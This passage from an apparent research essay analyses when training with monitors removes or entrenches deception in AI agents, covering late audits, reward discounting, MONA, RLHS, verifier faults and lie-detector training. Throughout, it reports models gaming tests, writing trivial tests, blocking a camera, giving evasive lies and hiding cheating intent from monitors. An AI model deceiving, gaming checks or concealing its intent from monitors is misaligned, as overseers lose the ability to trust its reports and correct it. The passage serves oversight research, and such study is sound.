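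An average over the whole episode hides this problem. If deceptions were spread evenly over the 200 steps, the monitor would catch 57% of them, far more than a third. But the policy chooses each action based on everything that has happened so far, so it can behave differently at step 20 and step 190. Training could make it honest early in a task and deceptive near the end, while the overall detection rate still looked good enough.

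The false report in the Lua example comes at the very end, where W is close to zero. To remove the incentive for it, the developer has to keep checking after the agent has stopped. If a final audit finds a surviving deception with probability a, the formula becomes

d = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − h)^W

With a at 1/3, even a deception in the last step reaches break-even, and one at step 190 has a 40% chance of detection.

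A final audit helps only if the training software can still use the result. *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed MARL* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with several agents, describes a simple program that stopped processing rewards when the episode ended. When every reward arrived k steps late, this program never processed the last k rewards, including the reward for reaching the goal. The fix was to store each action until its own reward arrived and to keep processing rewards after the episode ended. Without this fix, the program would also miss a penalty for deception near the end of an episode.

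A road-building programme in Indonesia gives some idea of what late audits can achieve with people. Olken's *Corruption Lecture* (2017) describes an experiment that raised the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% in randomly chosen villages. Auditors visited all of these villages after construction and some during it. Using core samples from the finished roads, engineers estimated that about 29% of the reported spending was missing in villages without the guaranteed audits and 20% in villages with them.

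The villages knew about the audits in advance, so this is partly because they anticipated them. Even with the audits, 20% remained. Auditors found some fault in 90% of villages, but most faults were in the paperwork, such as missing receipts, and few amounted to proof of theft. So a in the formula has to be the chance that an audit finds evidence the developer can act on, which may be much lower than the chance that an audit takes place.

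### When extra length helps the monitor

The formula makes long tasks look safer than they are if the chances of exposure are not independent from step to step. Suppose half of all deceptions have a 2% chance of exposure at each step, and the monitor cannot recognise the other half. The average chance at the first step is still 1%, but a deception at step 50 of the 200-step task has a 48% chance of detection rather than the formula's 78%, and extra steps cannot raise it above 50%. Monitors may also get worse as the record grows, as two of those tested in *The Oversight Gap* did.

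A longer task makes detection more likely if the agent has to keep up a deception at more points. For example, an agent that falsely claims at step 50 that a component works may have to fake the result each time a later test uses that component. If it has to do so 20 times, with a 5% chance of being caught each time, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

Many deceptions require no further action to maintain. If an agent deletes an inconvenient test and nothing later refers to it, the evidence may be visible in only one step of the record. Suppose a monitor can check only ten steps, picks them at random, and recognises any evidence it sees. Its chance of catching the deletion is 10% in a 100-step task and 1% in a 1,000-step task. If the evidence were visible in 20 of the 1,000 steps, the chance would be 18%, and the evidence would have to be visible in about 40 steps for the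 chance to reach a third.

When tasks get longer and the number of checks stays the same, deceptions that need constant support become more likely to be caught in time, and isolated ones become less likely to be. Training would then favour isolated deceptions.

### How a late penalty reaches an early step

Once the monitor has found a deception, the training algorithm still has to connect the penalty with the step that deserved it. Some algorithms *discount* later rewards, which means counting them for less the further away they are. Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, give the usual formula for the return credited to step t:

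Rₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a penalty 100 steps after the deception counts for 0.99^100, or 37%, of its full size.

Discounting favours deception when the gain comes early and the penalty late. Suppose a false claim passes a checkpoint that has its own reward, giving the agent an immediate gain of 1, and the penalty for detection is 3. If the penalty is immediate, deception breaks even at a detection probability of 1/3. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a penalty that arrives 100 steps later is worth only 1.1, so the monitor must catch 91% of such claims to remove the incentive. After a delay of 110 steps or more, the discounted penalty is smaller than the gain, and the agent benefits from deception even if detection is certain.

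When the only reward is a single number at the end, discounting shrinks the gain and the penalty equally, so the break-even point does not change. GRPO in its usual form does not discount, so a penalty at the end applies at full strength to step 1. It also applies at full strength to the honest steps, because all the steps share one advantage.

Over many episodes, some of this error cancels. In the earlier group of eight otherwise equal attempts, the one caught making a false report gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each. If all eight ran the same routine command, the advantages applied to that command add up to zero. But suppose the deceptive attempt was also the only one that examined a failing test carefully. That step gets −2.65, the same as the false report. If careful examination often comes before a false report, because it is how the agent finds out that it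 has failed, training may discourage the examination along with the deception. With hundreds of steps in each attempt, the algorithm needs many episodes to separate the steps that caused the penalty from those that merely accompanied it.

Sometimes it is impossible, even in principle, to tell from a log whether an action helped or did harm. Zhang gives a small example in which an agent's action always matches a hidden condition that the log does not contain, and every episode earns a reward of 1. Both explanations fit that log perfectly, so no analysis of the text can tell them apart. Zhang shows that a developer could find out by restoring the environment to its exact state before the step, trying a different action, continuing in the same way and comparing the rewards. A developer can do this for a sandboxed coding task with saved snapshots, but it is much harder when the agent has sent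 emails or changed a live website.

Another approach is to score each turn separately. *ProCAP* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge whether each turn complies with the task's requirements, uses known facts properly, and makes progress. Progress is worth +0.5 and good use of information +0.3. If a turn breaks a core requirement, including truthfulness, its score cannot exceed −0.9, even if it makes progress. The algorithm then centres these scores within the group and adds them to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

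This applies the penalty to the turn that caused it. It also provides a signal when every attempt in a group contains the same deception and gets the same final reward. On three sets of agent tasks, the method beat GRPO by an average of 4.1 points with a 4-billion-parameter model and 9.9 points with a 9-billion-parameter model. However, those figures measure task completion, and the experiments did not measure honesty.

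Scoring each turn will probably work less well against deception, for two reasons. The judge sees at most five earlier turns, so it could easily accept a false claim about a test that the agent ran forty turns before. The final reward also still counts, and in the first Lua group an undetected false report had an advantage of +1.29, which could outweigh a low score for the turn itself.

Huo and colleagues score actions by the environment's responses instead of using a judge. In a simulated household, "Nothing happens" counts against an action and "You open" counts in its favour. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method completed 95% of the household tasks, compared with 78% for GRPO. It is an easy way to find useless actions, but it can't catch a false entry in a report, because a file system responds the same way to false and true entries.

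### Holding back the reward

If the window for detection closes too early, the developer can extend it by delaying the reward. *FutureWorld* (2026) has to do this because it trains agents to search for information and estimate the probability of future events. The environment stores each attempt, waits until a scheduled time to look up what happened, and then computes the reward. This suits forecasts because their outcomes arrive on known dates and are easy to check, whereas a hidden software fault may take years to appear, or never appear.

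Economists have considered the same idea for people whose misconduct is hard to see. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, asked how to keep police officers and other enforcers from taking bribes. In Olken's summary of the model, an official earns a wage w and could earn v elsewhere. Someone offers a bribe b, and an official who accepts it is caught with probability p and loses the job. Honesty and corruption are equally attractive when

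w − v = b (1 − p) / p

To deter a $1,000 bribe, the job must pay $3,000 more than the alternative if p is 1/4, and $99,000 more if p is 1/100. The state can avoid overpaying its officials by charging them this premium in advance as the price of the job. The fee then works as a *bond*, which honest officials earn back and corrupt ones lose.

In theory, a large enough bond makes almost all checking unnecessary. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) derives the same result for ordinary employees. If shirking is worth 1 to a worker and the firm detects it with probability p, a bond of 1/p is enough, and the firm should spend nothing on monitoring. Yet about 7% of American private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors in 1983, and firms hardly ever asked for a bond. Dickens and colleagues consider several explanations, including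 workers' lack of cash and the employer's temptation to seize the money on a pretext, but find legal limits on penalty clauses and damage to morale the most plausible.

Neither of those obstacles exists in training, but a bond has no advantage over a fine there. If the developer deducts 1 from every attempt's reward at the start and refunds it to the attempts that pass inspection, the differences in reward between attempts are the same as if the developer had fined the caught ones 1. GRPO uses only those differences. People need to post bonds because they might otherwise leave or spend the money before anyone can collect a fine. A policy can do neither, so the delay is the only part of the idea that is useful for training.

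*Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) studies how long an employer should wait before paying an employee. The employer cannot see what the employee does and learns about it gradually from the consequences. Later pay can depend on better information, but the employee is impatient and must be paid more to make up for the wait. In an earlier version of the paper (Inderst and Opp, 2019), the best contract for an employee who does not mind risk has at most two payment dates. If the employee has poor alternatives elsewhere, the contract has a single payment date, chosen to maximise the information gained after allowing for impatience.

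That rule is easy to apply to the detection formula. If honest work is never flagged, the information gained by waiting W steps is just d. Let each step of waiting reduce the value of pay to the employee by 0.5% more than it reduces the cost to the employer. The best date is then the W that maximises

0.995^W × (1 − 0.99^W)

which is about 110 steps after the act, when the chance of detection is 67%. If impatience costs 1% per step, the best wait falls to 69 steps and the chance of detection to 50%. In both cases it is better to pay while a good deal of misconduct is still undiscovered than to wait for near certainty.

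A late reward does not have to be larger to have the same effect on a policy. Waiting instead hurts the developer, whose model learns nothing from an episode until its reward arrives. The trade-off still has the same form, and the first part of the wait is again the most valuable. With h at 1%, the first 100 steps of extra checking find 63% of deceptions, and the next 100 add only 23 percentage points.

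After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the United Kingdom required banks to defer the variable pay of senior risk-takers for three to seven years and made it possible to reclaim that pay for seven to ten. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021) argue in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* that such rules can backfire, because shareholders who want bankers to take risks can adjust parts of the contract that the rules don't cover, such as the fixed salary or the size of the bonus. In their model, moderate deferral reliably reduces risk only for bankers with lucrative offers elsewhere, and very long deferral always increases it.

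This theory is about banks, but part of it plausibly applies to AI developers. If a rule made them withhold final rewards for a month, they could still add intermediate rewards that the model receives immediately, and the model could learn to deceive to get those. A developer who voluntarily delays rewards to catch more deception has no reason to undermine the delay this way.

### Showing the evaluator what happened next

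A developer who cannot wait for the consequences can try to simulate them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots that advise shoppers. Only the chatbot can see a table of each product's features. In ordinary training from human feedback, the shopper rates the conversation as soon as it ends, so the rating depends on what the shopper expects from the purchase. The chatbot can raise those expectations by lying. One model trained this way told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the options had 8K resolution, when none did.

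Liang and colleagues had a second language model play the shopper before rating. The model made a decision, learned whether the product met the requirement, and then compared the two conversations. The simulated outcome depended on the product's real features, so a false claim could no longer improve it. In the terms used above, this moved the rating from before the window to after it.

A study with 200 people then tested both kinds of chatbot. *True utility* is −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product. The regret rate is based on whether buyers chose to return the item.

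| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People could not tell the chatbots apart until they learned what they had bought. An overseer who saw only the immediate ratings would have slightly preferred the worse chatbot. During training on immediate ratings, simulated shoppers' satisfaction rose steadily while their true utility fell, as the break-even formula predicts when d is close to zero.

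The model trained on later ratings also did better outside shopping. It averaged 0.50 on a set of tests for invented facts, compared with 0.43 for the model trained on immediate ratings and 0.44 for the original model.

The method can punish only deceptions that the simulated outcome reveals. In the study with people, participants who bought nothing received no further information, so a chatbot that used a false claim to talk them out of a suitable purchase would have gone unpunished. Liang and colleagues also note that one simple query may not capture cause and effect in a process with many stages. Simulating a purchase takes one comparison with a table of features, but simulating the Lua upgrade would require working out which programs the new interpreter breaks, which is most of the work of a proper audit.

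### Shortening the span over which reward is optimised

The remedies so far try to find more deception before the reward is final. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, instead removes the incentive for some deceptions, even if the monitor never finds them. It targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets an undeserved reward through at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone.

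In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for the rewards that follow it. If an agent disables a sensor at step 10 and gets more reward at step 40 as a result, that reward reinforces step 10. MONA instead reinforces each step using only its immediate reward and an *approval* score, which is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the step led to. Disabling the sensor is therefore not reinforced unless the overseer thinks it is a good idea at the time.

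Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In one setting, a Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. A judge scored whether the tests were correct but not whether they were thorough. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests, some with the same expected output every time, and then poor code that passed them. It got a high measured reward but scored low on hidden tests. Under MONA, passing the tests did not reinforce the way the model had written them. The model got a lower measured reward, but its code did better on the hidden tests.

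In another setting, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. The data were built so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, and its decisions got much worse when the researchers changed only the nationality in an application. The same change made little difference to the MONA model. The detection probability was close to zero for both models, so the monitor did not cause the gap between them.

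The remaining setting is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the released data that, after ordinary training, the agent exploited the blocked camera in 91.5% of episodes. After training with MONA, it did so in 0% of episodes and did the task as intended in 99.9%.

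Farquhar and colleagues also used the grid to vary how many future steps of reward counted. The agent became more likely to block the camera as that number rose. Unlike a discount, a limit of 20 steps counts rewards within those steps in full and gives no direct credit for later ones. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a step still gets 37% of the credit for a profit 100 steps later, which may be enough to reinforce that step.

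MONA does not prevent deception that takes a single step. In the programming setting, the model could still write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, because that earns its reward immediately. MONA also does not prevent the false report at the end of the Lua upgrade, which needs no preparation and has the shortest detection window. MONA removes the incentive for early preparation, and a final audit complements it by covering the last few steps, where no other check has time to work.

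### Foresight or hindsight

RLHS recommends that evaluators know the outcome before they judge, while MONA recommends that they not know it and supports this with an experiment. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval score on what happened when a fixed copy of the model completed the task. The trained model soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to the profitable decision, and nationality again affected the loans. MONA's protection was lost even though training still optimized only one step ahead.

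The two results are compatible because the agents can change different things. A shopping chatbot can change what the customer believes but not whether a television has 8K resolution, so the outcome is reliable evidence of whether it misled the customer. An agent that can edit tests, disable sensors or influence whoever finishes the job can change the outcome itself, so an evaluator who is shown that outcome rewards the tampering. Agents on long tasks with real tools are usually closer to the second kind. Hindsight is still useful for them if it relies on evidence the agent cannot change, such as the hidden tests.

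Relying on foresight requires the overseer to judge each step well enough to guide the agent, and good strategies that the overseer does not understand go unrewarded. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have produced the famous 37th move of the Go program AlphaGo, which top players at first took for a mistake. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because they considered the risks still limited and better monitoring a simpler remedy. Their judgement about risk may no longer hold, since they made it eighteen months before the attack on Hugging Face. The evidence for MONA on long tasks is also still limited, because both of its language-model settings had only two steps per episode.

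The 99.9% success rate in the grid also came from an approval score computed from a known good policy, which no developer of a coding agent has. Heath replaced it with scores from a small trained classifier. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this to too little training, since the runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. The lack of cheating is therefore weak evidence, since an agent that has barely learned the task has had little chance to learn to cheat.

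## When the model can learn to hide from the monitor

The detection probability depends partly on how the model deceives, though most of the calculations so far treated it as determined by the monitor and the task. In an earlier example, the monitor caught one form of deception far more often than another. Training can move the policy towards the form that the monitor catches less often, which lowers the detection probability even if the monitor stays the same.

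### Errors the model cannot influence

Some errors give a policy nothing to exploit. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied training with a *verifier*, a program that marks each answer right or wrong, when its mistakes are random. The verifier rewards a correct answer with probability TPR (the true positive rate) and an incorrect one with probability FPR (the false positive rate), whatever the answer looks like. On average, a correct answer therefore earns more than an incorrect one by

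J = TPR − FPR

GRPO divides this difference by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes its size but not its sign. If p is the probability of an incorrect answer and η is the learning rate, then in the simplest version of the model p changes at the rate

−η × (J / σ) × p² (1 − p)²

According to Rad and colleagues, p falls towards zero as long as J is positive. Random errors only slow the fall, so training with a J of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier. If J is zero, training doesn't push p in either direction, and if J is negative, the model gets steadily worse.

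If we count an incorrect answer as a deception, TPR is 1 − f and FPR is 1 − d, so J is d − f, the same difference that determined whether a fine helps. The condition is easy to meet because a correct answer here earns as much as an undetected incorrect one. It also assumes that the model sometimes answers correctly. If it never does, the algorithm has no correct answers to reinforce and p stays at 1.

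Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems and flipping the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the test problems on the first attempt.

| J | Type of error | Solved after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | None | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | Both | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | Correct answers rejected | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | Wrong answers accepted | 14.6% |
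| 0 | Both | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | Both | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed at J = 0, as predicted. It is less certain that the noisy runs would reach the same end point as the others, because they were still behind when training stopped after 1,410 steps. The theory also predicts the same end point only when there is no penalty for moving away from a reference model, since with that penalty the final error rate depends on J.

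### Errors the model can trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studied verifier errors that depended on what the model wrote. The model had to add and subtract decimals, and the researchers built specific faults into an otherwise perfect verifier. One version accepted any answer, right or wrong, that contained the word "Certainly", and another accepted any answer that contained "python".

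With "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word and then mostly did the sum properly, but it stopped improving too early. With "python", it learned to write some Python code and make up the output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, gives final scores of 64.3% for "Certainly", 0.6% for "python" and 85.6% for a perfect verifier.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how well the behaviour that comes with a trigger fits the real task. They measure this with the *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give answers containing the trigger. Common triggers lead to collapse when their conditional advantage is negative and to a plateau when it is positive. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage usually disappear before the policy can exploit them.

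The verifier's error rate at the start of training was a poor guide to how well the trained model did. One verifier accepted answers close to the right one. By about step 50, nearly every wrong answer the model gave was close enough to pass, so J had fallen almost to zero. When the researchers halved the accepted range by allowing errors on only one side of the right answer, the verifier made fewer mistakes at first but the trained model did worse.

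Wrong rejections were much less harmful, even when the model could influence them. A verifier that rejected every correct answer written in English merely delayed learning, because one model switched to Chinese and the other learned to fool the language detector. A monitor that misses a false report has wrongly accepted it, which is the more dangerous error.

Real verifiers can fail in the same way. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the judge, a language model, favored phrases that introduce reasoning. About 94% of the trained policy's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". In another study they review, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

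But not every persistent fault leads to this. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, compared two sets of tests for the same 250 programming tasks. The original set had about three tests per task and accepted some wrong programs every time they appeared, while the other had about a hundred per task. After 400 steps, the model trained on the original set had earned 8.4 points more reward in training than the model trained on the larger set, but it scored only 0.2 points lower on new tasks, with an upper bound of 0.75 on that gap.

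The share of wrong programs among the rewarded ones did not grow, and untrained models already made the same mistakes. One reason is that a correct program and a wrong one that passes get the same reward, so training does not favor either. Also, a wrong program that passes one task's tests is probably no use on the next task, whereas "python" worked on all of them. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so larger ones might find a more general weakness.

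Gupta and Joshi conclude that an error's harm depends more on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error than on how often it occurs. They report that the policy in the arithmetic experiment did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Deceptions that a monitor misses at random should therefore be less dangerous than ones it misses because of how they look.

### When a penalty makes hiding worthwhile

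Hochberg derives the conditions under which a policy learns to hide, starting from an analogy with evolution. Charles Ofria ran an experiment with self-copying computer programs in which he eliminated any program that copied itself faster than its parent in a separate test. The programs evolved to recognise the test and stop copying themselves while it ran.

In Hochberg's model, an agent can work honestly, cheat overtly, cheat in a concealed way or report that the task is unsolvable. Success earns a reward of 1, while a report earns nothing unless the developer rewards it. Honest work on a solvable task lowers the agent's payoff by e, any attempt to cheat lowers it by k, and concealment lowers it by a further c. The monitor detects overt cheating with probability d_O and concealed cheating with the lower probability d_K. An agent caught cheating loses the reward but faces no other penalty.

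The table gives the average payoffs on an unsolvable task, using Hochberg's example values of k = 0.01, c = 0.02, d_O = 0.9 and d_K = 0.1.

| Behaviour | Without a penalty | With the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest work, which must fail | 0 | 0 |
| Overt cheating | 1 − k = 0.99 | 1 − d_O − k = 0.09 |
| Concealed cheating | 1 − c − k = 0.97 | 1 − d_K − c − k = 0.87 |

Without a penalty, concealment is a small waste of effort. With one, it pays more than overt cheating if

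1 − d_K − c − k > 1 − d_O − k

which simplifies to

d_O − d_K > c

Hiding benefits the model when it reduces the chance of detection by more than c, the reward the model gives up to hide. In the example, hiding reduces that chance by 0.8 and the model gives up 0.02. Adding a fine of φ changes the condition to (1 + φ)(d_O − d_K) > c, which makes hiding even more attractive relative to overt cheating.

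For the penalty to remove cheating from unsolvable tasks altogether, concealed cheating must also earn less than the zero from giving up. That requires

d_K > 1 − c − k

or 97% in the example. The earlier break-even formula gave 100% for unsolvable tasks with only the reward at stake, and the two small costs account for the difference. The formula still works if we use the right detection probability, which is that of the best-paid form of deception available to the policy. The 90% that the monitor achieves on overt cheating is irrelevant once the policy has another option.

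### Tasks the model expects to fail

The agent may not know whether a task is solvable. Hochberg uses w for the agent's belief that a task is unsolvable, which in the model equals the share of unsolvable tasks among those the agent cannot tell apart. Honest work then earns (1 − w)(1 − e) on average, while cheating earns the same at any w. With e at 0.05, concealed cheating pays more than honest work when

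w > 1 − 0.87 / 0.95

or about 8%. Under the penalty, the agent works honestly on tasks it is very likely to be able to solve and cheats secretly on the rest.

We can also turn the calculation round and ask how much concealed cheating the monitor must catch at each level of belief.

| Chance that the task is unsolvable | Average payoff of honest work | d_K needed to make honesty pay more |
| --- | --- | --- |
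| 10% | 0.86 | 12% |
| 30% | 0.67 | 31% |
| 50% | 0.48 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.19 | 78% |
| 100% | 0 | 97% |

With these low costs, d* stays close to the model's failure rate, which was the earlier result for a developer who only withholds the reward. On tasks as long as a model's METR time horizon, where it succeeds half the time, the monitor would have to catch about half of the concealed cheating. On longer tasks it would have to catch more, and the record is also harder to check.

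Hochberg also trained a small neural network in this setting. When the network got only a noisy signal of which tasks were solvable, it secretly cheated on 43% of the solvable tasks as well. When it got no signal and 30% of tasks were unsolvable, it first became honest on every task and later secretly cheated on every task. A developer who stopped checking after the first stage would have thought the penalty had worked.

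### How long hiding takes to spread

Concealed cheating may be rare when the penalty starts. In Hochberg's model, the logarithm of its frequency relative to overt cheating rises at a constant rate, which is the product of the learning rate s, the share q of unsolvable tasks and the advantage of concealment. It overtakes overt cheating after a time

τ = ln(y_O / y_K) / [s × q × (d_O − d_K − c)]

where y_O and y_K are the frequencies of overt and concealed cheating on unsolvable tasks when the penalty begins. In the example, overt cheating starts out almost 19 times as common and τ is 5 units of training time. If concealed cheating were ten times rarer, τ would rise only to about 9, because the formula depends on the logarithm of the ratio.

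Meanwhile, the share of episodes flagged by the monitor falls from 29% to 3%. By the end, the model still cheats in 30% of episodes and conceals almost all of this cheating.

The wait can be far longer under a policy-gradient algorithm, where rare behaviours spread more slowly. In Hochberg's simulations with plain gradient ascent, concealment took off after a median of 250 updates when it began at 1% of attempts, and after 18,450 when it began at 0.1%. In 7 of the 20 runs that began at 0.1%, it had not taken off after 20,000 updates. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the size of each step, concealment took off after an average of 100 updates starting from 1%, and 775 starting from 0.01%. Developers commonly train language models with Adam-type optimisers, so the initial rarity of concealment may not offer much protection.

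### Training against a lie detector

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) is the most direct test of these ideas on language models. Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one question, the assistant for an entertainment app has a log showing that it recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened lately. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

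Their lie detector was a simple statistical classifier applied to the internal activations of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it on 5% of the data, assuming that expensive reviewers had labelled the lies there, and used it to score the rest. A truthful answer earned a reward of 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1, as in the earlier example where d* is 1/3. These rewards represent a situation in which ordinary reviewers prefer lies to truthful answers, but expensive reviewers penalise the lies that the detector sends them.

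Cundy and Gleave used these rewards to generate choices between the two answers to each question, instead of giving the rewards to the model directly. In these choices, an undetected lie beat the truth about 73% of the time. They then trained a model in one of two ways.

- With GRPO, they first trained a reward model on the choices. The policy then wrote eight answers to each question, and the algorithm reinforced those that the reward model scored highest.
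- With DPO, or Direct Preference Optimization, the policy learned from the recorded pairs of answers and wrote none of its own during training.

They varied the detector's *sensitivity*, the share of the dataset's lies that it caught. Below a sensitivity of about 70% to 75%, the GRPO policies lied in over 85% of their answers. At high sensitivity they were mostly honest. A policy trained at 95% sensitivity lied in 8% of sampled answers, and one trained at 57% lied in 93%. The DPO policies' lying rate changed gradually with sensitivity and stayed below 25% at realistic sensitivities. In one run at 82% sensitivity, it was 15%.

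The strength of the pull towards the reference model, which was mostly honest here, also made a large difference when the detector caught about 70% of lies. A strong pull brought the rate of lying towards zero, while with a weak pull around 90% of answers were undetected lies. With the weakest pull, almost every answer followed one template, beginning "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest". The strength of the pull mattered much less when the detector caught about 90% of lies.

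Cundy and Gleave also tried treating the detector's flag as final, without an expensive review, so truthful answers sometimes lost reward. Lying fell as the detector's sensitivity rose to between 80% and 90%, then rose again above 90%, where false alarms became common. This result is preliminary and depends partly on one unusual run, but it agrees with the earlier calculation that false alarms weaken the incentive to be honest.

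### Why one third was not enough

At a sensitivity of 57%, the average reward for lying should be 0.29 (2 − 3 × 0.57), well below the reward of 1 for honesty, but the policy still learned to lie almost every time.

The 57% applies to the lies in the dataset, which other language models wrote. The policy learned to write different ones. In one test question, a visitor to a virtual museum asks whether independent auditors have verified a company's environmental claims, which are made up. The detector gave the dataset's plain "yes" a 99.999% probability of being a lie. One trained policy answered that the exhibit drew on public reports, that the company's goals were part of its "verified corporate strategies" and that no independent verification was required. The detector gave this answer a 0.06% probability of being a lie.

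Suppose the detector catches only 5% of lies in the new style. Their average reward is 2 − 3 × 0.05, or 1.85, so they easily earn more than honest answers. The algorithm can make detected lies rarer while making evasive ones more common. The average reward for all lies matters only while the policy cannot separate the two kinds.

We also need to explain why the policies became honest at all, since some lies escape even a detector that catches 95% of the dataset's lies, and the policy might be expected to find them. Cundy and Gleave's explanation is that the policy learns from the reward model, whose only information about the detector comes from the choices in the training data. When few lies escape, the reward model has few examples from which to learn what those lies have in common.

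The sensitivity needed to favor honesty depends on how well the reward model can predict which lies will escape detection. With no ability to predict this, the reward model would give every lie the same score, and training would favor honesty above a sensitivity of roughly a third. If its predictions were perfect, it would score escaping lies above the truth, and training would favor deception at any sensitivity below 100%. The observed change at 70% to 75% lies between these extremes.

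Another experiment supports this explanation. When Cundy and Gleave gave the reward model the exact rewards, it became better at recognising lies that the detector missed, and the policies needed a more sensitive detector to become honest. But Cundy and Gleave doubt that this is the full explanation. With the improved reward model, raising the detector's sensitivity from 70% to 88% reduced the share of missed lies that the reward model recognised from about 55% to 35%, while the policy's rate of lying fell much further, from about 90% to 25%. The pull towards an honest reference model probably accounts for some of the remaining drop in lying.

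The 70% to 75% threshold is therefore not a safe one for other systems. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to learn evasion from fewer examples, which would raise the threshold, though they saw no clear trend between 1 and 8 billion parameters. They also doubt that developers of reasoning models could use such a strong pull towards a reference model. The answers in the experiment were at most 103 tokens long, and a policy has many more ways to vary a deception on long agent tasks. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verification on such tasks.

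Heavier penalties do not always lead to more hiding. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), in which Cundy and Gleave were also involved, rewarded coding models for passing a visible test and penalised them according to deception detectors that read their activations. It counted a policy as deceptive if its pass rate on the visible test exceeded its pass rate on all tests by more than 30 percentage points. Hochberg reanalysed the released runs and found gaps this large in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty, 46 of 86 with the lightest penalty, 31 of 90 with a medium one and 13 of 90 with the heaviest.

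In this case, stronger penalties were associated with less deception. But a low detector score was still weak evidence of honesty, because 75 of the 119 penalised runs that ended with a low score had a gap of more than 10 points.

### When every attempt in the group is deceptive

GRPO has a further weakness once deception is common. Suppose all eight attempts at a task are deceptive and the monitor catches six. With Cundy and Gleave's rewards, the six caught attempts get −1 each and the other two get 2. The average is −0.25, while an honest attempt would earn 1, so we might expect the update to discourage deception.

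In fact, the caught attempts get an advantage of −0.58 each and the undetected ones +1.73 each, which add up to zero. To see what this does, split the probability of each attempt into the probability that the policy deceives at all and the probability that it then deceives in this particular way. The whole group's effect on the probability of deceiving at all is proportional to

(A₁ + A₂ + … + A₈) × ∇ log P(deceive)

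The algorithm subtracts the group mean, so the advantages within a group always sum to zero and this term vanishes. The rest of the update moves probability from the forms of deception the monitor caught to those it missed. Increasing the penalty or omitting the division by the standard deviation cannot change this. Because the weights are shared, the update may also shift some probability to honest behaviour, but the group provides no signal in that direction.

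A single honest attempt lets the algorithm compare honesty with lying. If one of the six caught attempts had been honest and earned 1, its advantage would have been about +0.76. The two undetected lies would still have received more, about +1.51 each, so the update would have favoured both honesty and undetected lies over detected ones.

If a policy deceives in a share p of its attempts at a task, the chance that all eight attempts in a group are deceptive is p⁸. At 22%, the rate at which the original Llama model lied in Cundy and Gleave's tests, this almost never happens. At 93%, the rate after training with the 57% detector, it happens in 56% of groups, and at 99% it happens in 92%. The argument therefore helps to explain why deception is hard to remove once it is common, but not how it starts. A developer who improves the monitor at that stage may mainly teach the policy to deceive in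 new ways, unless the groups also include honest attempts from another source.

Zhang found a milder version of this problem in a study of weak tests. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program, every program that passed the weak tests failed the fuller tests. Those programs received all of the group's positive advantage, although the problem did not grow.

### Keeping the monitor's flags out of training

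Bowen Baker and colleagues reported a well-known case of hiding in 2025. They trained a reasoning model on coding tasks and penalised it when a second language model found signs of cheating in its reasoning. According to Hochberg, limited training of this kind produced a more capable and better-behaved model. With prolonged training, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intent in its reasoning.

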